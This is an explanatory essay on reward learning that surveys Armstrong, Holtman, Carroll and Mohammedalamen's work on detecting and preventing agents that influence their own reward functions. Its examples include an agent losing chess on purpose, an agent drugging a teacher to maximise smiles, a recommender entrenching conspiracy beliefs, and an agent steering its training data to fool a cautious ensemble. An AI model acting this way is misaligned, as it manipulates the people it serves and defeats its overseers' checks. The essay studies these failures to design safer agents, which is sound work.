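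If an agent sacrifices reward with certainty on a history it can reach, then some other policy scores higher from that point on under every weighted average of the candidate reward functions. The agent is therefore not maximising any fixed weighted average of them.

The history has to be reachable because plans for situations that never arise don't affect any average. A robot that never enters the cellar loses nothing by having a wasteful plan for the cellar.

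Failing to maximise a fixed mixture of reward functions isn't a fault in itself. The robot that asks its owner whether to cook or wash doesn't maximise one, and it does exactly what its owner wants. But that robot's policy can be optimal when the agent has no influence over which function it learns. A policy that guarantees a sacrifice of reward can't be optimal under that condition, so an agent that follows one either can change its chances of learning some candidate function or isn't maximising its value at all, perhaps because its training ended too early.

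Changing what the agent stands to gain can help tell these apart. A child who gives up a point to hear its mother say "banker" will stop once it knows its father would say "banker" too, but one who asks its mother because it has forgotten the penalty will keep asking her.

The size of a sacrifice puts a lower limit on the incentive behind it. If an agent that maximises its value loses at least d points under every candidate, it must gain at least d points from the change of reward function, since otherwise it would have chosen the other policy. The incentive may be much larger than the sacrifice, as it was in the grid, where the agent gave up 0.4 points for a change worth 5. Neither number measures harm, and the only result in the grid was that the agent walked further than it needed to.

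### Two children who behave alike

Someone who doesn't know the candidate reward functions can't detect a sacrifice by watching the agent, because its behaviour is still optimal for a single fixed reward function. Armstrong and colleagues warn that such behaviour doesn't show whether the learning process is riggable.

For the child who loses a point by asking its mother, the single function gives 9 to MB, 0 to MD, 10 to FB and 1 to FD. A second child, who learns nothing about careers but enjoys hearing the word "banker", could have a reward function with the same four values. It would get 10 points for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor", and lose a point for the longer trip to its mother.

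If both children know that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", both ask the mother. The first child sacrifices reward with certainty, because asking the father scores one point more under both R_B and R_D. The second child has only one candidate reward function, under which asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 1, so it sacrifices nothing.

An observer could control what both parents say, tell the children in advance, and repeat the experiment any number of times without finding a difference between the children. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know which functions each child might adopt and how a parent's answer selects one. The designers of the grid agent had this information because they wrote its learning rule. For a language model trained on people's ratings, someone would first have to reconstruct that information.

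A guaranteed sacrifice is therefore evidence about how well an agent's design suits its purpose. Someone has reason to object to the child's behaviour if they wanted it to find out which career to pursue, but not if they wanted it to hear the word "banker".

### Losing at chess on purpose

The chess player that can swap its reward functions before the coin toss shows how much a learning agent can do without sacrificing anything. Here R_W gives a point if white wins, and R_B (B for black in this example) gives a point if white doesn't. The table leaves out draws and uses the same success rates as before, 60% when the agent tries to win and 95% when it tries to lose.

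| Does the agent swap? | Side it plays | Function it learns | Average under R_W | Average under R_B | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | White | R_W | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No | Black | R_B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yes | White | R_B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yes | Black | R_W | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Because the coin makes both sides equally likely, the average under R_W is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5 without the swap and ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5 with it. The averages under R_B are also 0.5 in both cases, so even comparing plain averages gives no reason to prefer either policy, yet the agent prefers to swap and lose.

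Designers can use the conditional score to detect the problem if they state which function they consider correct. Presumably they want the agent to win for whichever side it plays, so R_W is correct when it plays white and R_B when it plays black. An agent that doesn't swap then has a conditional score of 0.6 under both functions, and one that does has 0.05. The designers have to supply this link because the agent's learning process pairs white with either R_W or R_B, depending on whether the agent has swapped.

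They could build the link into the agent with the default-policy method, using "don't swap" as the default, so that swapping would achieve nothing.

Knowing only that a learning process is uninfluenceable is not enough reason to trust an agent. By the theorem about counterparts, some uninfluenceable process makes the first agent's policy optimal too. For the coin example, the construction uses three reward functions: 2R_W − ½, 2R_B − ½, and a constant ½. An agent that swaps and finds itself playing white then gives equal probability to 2R_B − ½ and the constant. These average to R_B, so it tries to lose, just as the first agent does, even though it can't influence its reward function.

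### A reward for smiles

The long comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* makes a simpler objection to uninfluenceable processes. The commenter is almost certainly Koen Holtman, because he describes a paper on counterfactual planning as his own, and Holtman is the sole author of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The commenter also describes *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) as his own, and Holtman presented an earlier version of that paper at a conference.

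Holtman imagines a reward function that measures how much an agent's human teacher smiles over the whole run. The learning process gives this function probability 1 on every history. The agent can't change that, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

Judging agents by dominance gives the wrong answer in this case. Suppose the teacher smiles at most 50 times in a run without the drug and at least 500 times with it. The smile function is the only candidate reward function, so an agent that leaves the teacher alone is certain to sacrifice reward compared with one that injects the drug. A designer who rejected agents for such sacrifices would reject the harmless one.

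Holtman concludes that the mathematical route taken in the 2020 paper is probably a dead end. Uninfluenceability still allows the agent to use the teacher's mind as one means of producing reward. He suggests adding constraints, perhaps with a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He also thinks it would be more natural to look for useful constraints on the environment first, and to constrain the learning process only if the environment lacks them. He still considers uninfluenceability desirable in an agent.

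The smile example doesn't contradict any of the paper's theorems. Armstrong and colleagues state that nobody can manipulate an uninfluenceable learning process, and the agent in the example manipulates only the teacher, not the process. In his announcement, Armstrong also puts the question of how an agent learns before the question of what it should learn, and the smile function is a bad answer to the second question. But the example shows that a designer who has settled how an agent learns may have made little progress on what it should learn.

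The AI that asks one of two guards at random about cake and death, and adopts the answer, makes the same point about an agent that does learn something. If the guard says "cake", either he is truthful and humans prefer cake, or he is lying and they prefer death. Suppose that before asking, the AI gave humans a 90% chance of preferring cake. The answer "cake" is equally likely whatever humans prefer:

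- If they prefer cake, the AI hears "cake" when it picks the truthful guard, which happens half the time.
- If they prefer death, it hears "cake" when it picks the liar, which also happens half the time.

The chance that humans prefer cake therefore stays at 90% whichever answer the guard gives, even though the AI becomes certain of its reward function. If the guard says "death", the AI maximises death. Because its learning process is uninfluenceable, the AI never sacrifices reward with certainty, but in half of all runs it acts on the opposite of what humans prefer.

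Holtman's own approach is to have an agent work out which action would be best in an imaginary world that deliberately differs from the real one, then take that action in the real world. In one of his designs, people can use a terminal to improve the reward function, and the choice of imaginary world suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate this process. People could use such a terminal to replace the smile function. Until they did, the function would presumably still reward drugging them, so it would matter how much the agent could do before anyone noticed.

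### What the candidates leave out

The smile function has an obvious flaw, but any list of candidate reward functions can omit something people care about. Suppose a robot must cross a room to work, and a cat is asleep on the direct route. Going around the cat takes two extra turns. One candidate rewards cooking, the other rewards washing, and both subtract 0.1 per turn.

| | Walk over the cat | Go round the cat |
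|---|---|---|
| Score for cooking, if the robot cooks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score for washing, if the robot cooks | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| What the owner also cares about | Cat hurt | Cat unhurt |

If nothing is random and the robot cooks whether or not it goes round the cat, going round sacrifices reward with certainty. The owner would still want it to go round. The cat doesn't appear in either reward function, so the test counts only the two lost turns.

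Adding a candidate reward function that gives points for leaving the cat alone would remove the dominance. Designers might therefore want a long list that includes whatever people turn out to want, since a short one may cause good behaviour to fail the test. But each addition can only make dominance rarer, and a single constant function rules it out altogether, so every agent passes.

### Acting only when every function approves

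Dominance can also serve as a rule for when an agent may act. Unambiguous desirability, the standard that Carroll and colleagues propose for people whose preferences change, is a rule of this kind. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an AI system's actions. Each cognitive state θ comes with its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the outside world, the cognitive state, or both. A policy π is **unambiguously desirable** if

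J(π, R_θ) ≥ J(π_noop, R_θ)

for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach under some policy, where J is the average total score, as before, and π_noop is the policy of never doing anything.

The rule compares a policy's average reward with that of inaction, so a single run may still turn out worse than inaction. Inaction itself always passes because the rule allows ties. The rule scores every policy under all the reward functions, whichever one the person ends up with, so an agent can't make a policy acceptable by changing the person's mind.

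The rule alone doesn't prevent guaranteed sacrifices. Suppose the child could also ask nobody, which scores 0 under both R_B and R_D. With the penalty, asking the mother scores 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, so it is unambiguously desirable, even though asking the father scores 10 and 1, one point more under each.

Carroll and colleagues exclude such cases by adding a second condition. Among the policies that pass the first, they accept only those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy does at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one. They call the combination ParetoUD. If the candidate reward functions are those the person could come to have, a policy that meets both conditions can't sacrifice reward with certainty on any history it can reach. If it did, the agent could switch to the better policy on that history. The resulting policy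 would score higher under every function, so it would pass too, and the original would not be efficient.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The rule is much harder to satisfy when the functions disagree, as they do for Bob. Showing him conspiracy theories at any step scores −100 under his original reward function and 100 under the function he would have as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 under both. Showing him the theories also makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his original views.

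A policy that shows him conspiracy theories an average of k times scores −100k under the first reward function and 100k under the second. It is unambiguously desirable only if −100k ≥ 0, which requires k = 0, so the only permitted policy is inaction.

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives. These differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions they use to score each step. The last two columns of the table apply their definitions to Bob over three steps, using the numbers above.

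| Objective | What scores each step | If Bob starts with his original views | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The function he has at that step | Show him theories every time | Every time |
| Final reward | The function he has at the end | Every time | Every time |
| Initial reward | The function he has at the start | Never | Every time |
| Natural shifts reward | The function he would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | Never | Once, at the first step |
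| Constrained real-time reward | The function he has at that step, with a ban on changing how his preferences develop | Never | Never |
| Myopic reward | The function he has at that step, ignoring later steps | Never | Every time |
| Privileged reward | One function that the designers select | Depends on the function | Depends on the function |
| ParetoUD | All his possible functions, each compared with inaction | Never | Never |

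Under real-time reward, the system accepts a score of −100 at the first step because Bob then rates each later step at 100. Over three steps it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 0 for inaction, and it gets more over a longer run. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to this objective. They compare the usual method of training language models on human preferences to final reward, because people judge the model's answers after it has had a chance to persuade them.

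Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to change him if he starts with his original views, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will act to keep him one. If he returns to his original views by chance, it will show him more conspiracy theories until he believes them again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because Bob would keep asking for conspiracy theories.

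A system that acts on someone's initial preferences can even have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he was a poet, he would hate it, and his new reward function would give −10 at every step. A system that maximises his initial reward function would still make him a poet and keep him one.

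Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. Under the constrained version of real-time reward, inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples, and they expect the same of ParetoUD in many settings. Every objective except ParetoUD can also select a policy that leaves the person worse off than inaction would, according to at least one of the person's possible reward functions.

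Choosing the "right" reward function for Bob would avoid the deadlock, but we can't tell from the numbers which one that is. The same scores could describe someone who hates exercise but would come to love it if a coach pushed them to start. Many people would welcome the coach's influence and object to the influence on Bob. The rule forbids both, because in each case one function favours the influence and the other opposes it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, its designers may need to reconsider whether to build it.

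### How much the rule permits

A rule that forbids an action only if it is worse than inaction under every reward function is very permissive, while a rule that allows an action only if it is better under every function is very restrictive. Adding functions makes both kinds of agreement rarer. Suppose an action is equally likely to be better or worse than inaction under each of ten functions, independently of the others. The chance that it is worse under all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it is better under all ten is the same. In the other 1,022 cases, the first rule allows the action and the second forbids it.

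Reward functions for the same person are unlikely to be this independent. Most of Bob's possible selves would presumably want a system to warn him about a fire. The calculation shows why the restrictive rule is useful only when the reward functions agree a good deal. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that disagreement has to be limited for any action to pass.

When a person's wish is settled and the agent just doesn't know what it is, designers can relax the rule by using conditional scores instead of plain averages. The robot could then ask whether to cook or wash. This doesn't help with Bob, because no single reward function is correct for him.

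Both versions also depend on what counts as doing nothing. A driverless car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, so nearly any other behaviour beats inaction under every reward function. The rule would then permit very bad driving, though the efficiency condition would exclude some of it. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and advise particular caution about influence in those cases.

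### Allowing some disagreement

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise between following an average and requiring every function to agree. The researchers train an agent on pictures of handwritten digits. It gets one point for naming the digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also choose an eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help and always earns 0.25 points. The researchers then show the agent pictures of clothes or letters.

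An agent that relied on one neural network's reward predictions asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothes. The network had not been trained on clothes, but it usually predicted a high enough reward for one of the ten digits that the agent chose a digit instead of asking.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead train many networks on the same digits from different starting points. The networks' outputs are mostly similar for digits but tend to differ for unfamiliar pictures. The algorithm repeatedly samples N of the networks' reward functions and improves the policy's average score under the k functions that give it the lowest scores. Setting k equal to N gives an ordinary average, while a small k and a large N make the method close to planning for the worst case.

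In an invented example, ten networks predict the reward for answering "5". For an image of a boot, four predict 1 and six predict 0. For a smudged 5, nine predict 1 and one predicts 0. Asking for help is always worth 0.25.

| Average taken over | Predicted reward for calling the boot "5" | Predicted reward for calling the smudged digit "5" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten networks | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| The seven lowest | 0.14 | 0.86 |
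| The two lowest | 0 | 0.50 |
| The lowest one | 0 | 0 |

An agent that uses all ten networks calls the boot a 5. An agent that names a digit only if every network scores that answer above asking for help won't name the smudged digit, because one network scores it lower. An agent that uses the seven lowest scores, or the two lowest, asks for help with the boot and names the smudged digit. In the researchers' own experiments, the policies became more cautious as k fell relative to N, without anyone telling the agent which action was safe.

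This flexibility makes the method depend on how the reward functions are scaled, unlike the stricter rule. The stricter rule uses each function only to compare an action with inaction, so adding 100 to all of one function's values changes nothing. But under the flexible rule, adding 100 to one of the ten networks' predictions would keep that network out of the lowest seven, so its predictions could no longer count against an action. The digit task avoids this problem because every network learns from the same rewards, on the same scale. Reward functions that represent different things a person might want have no common scale.

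The method also can't detect an error that all the networks share. If the training rewards left out the cat, every network would probably leave it out too, so their agreement would be no reason for confidence.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues study agents that receive no further rewards and don't update their policies after deployment, so these agents can't influence what the networks learn. An agent that kept learning might get past the caution by steering its own training data until the networks agreed on a generous reward. A designer who saw only that agreement might mistake it for knowledge.
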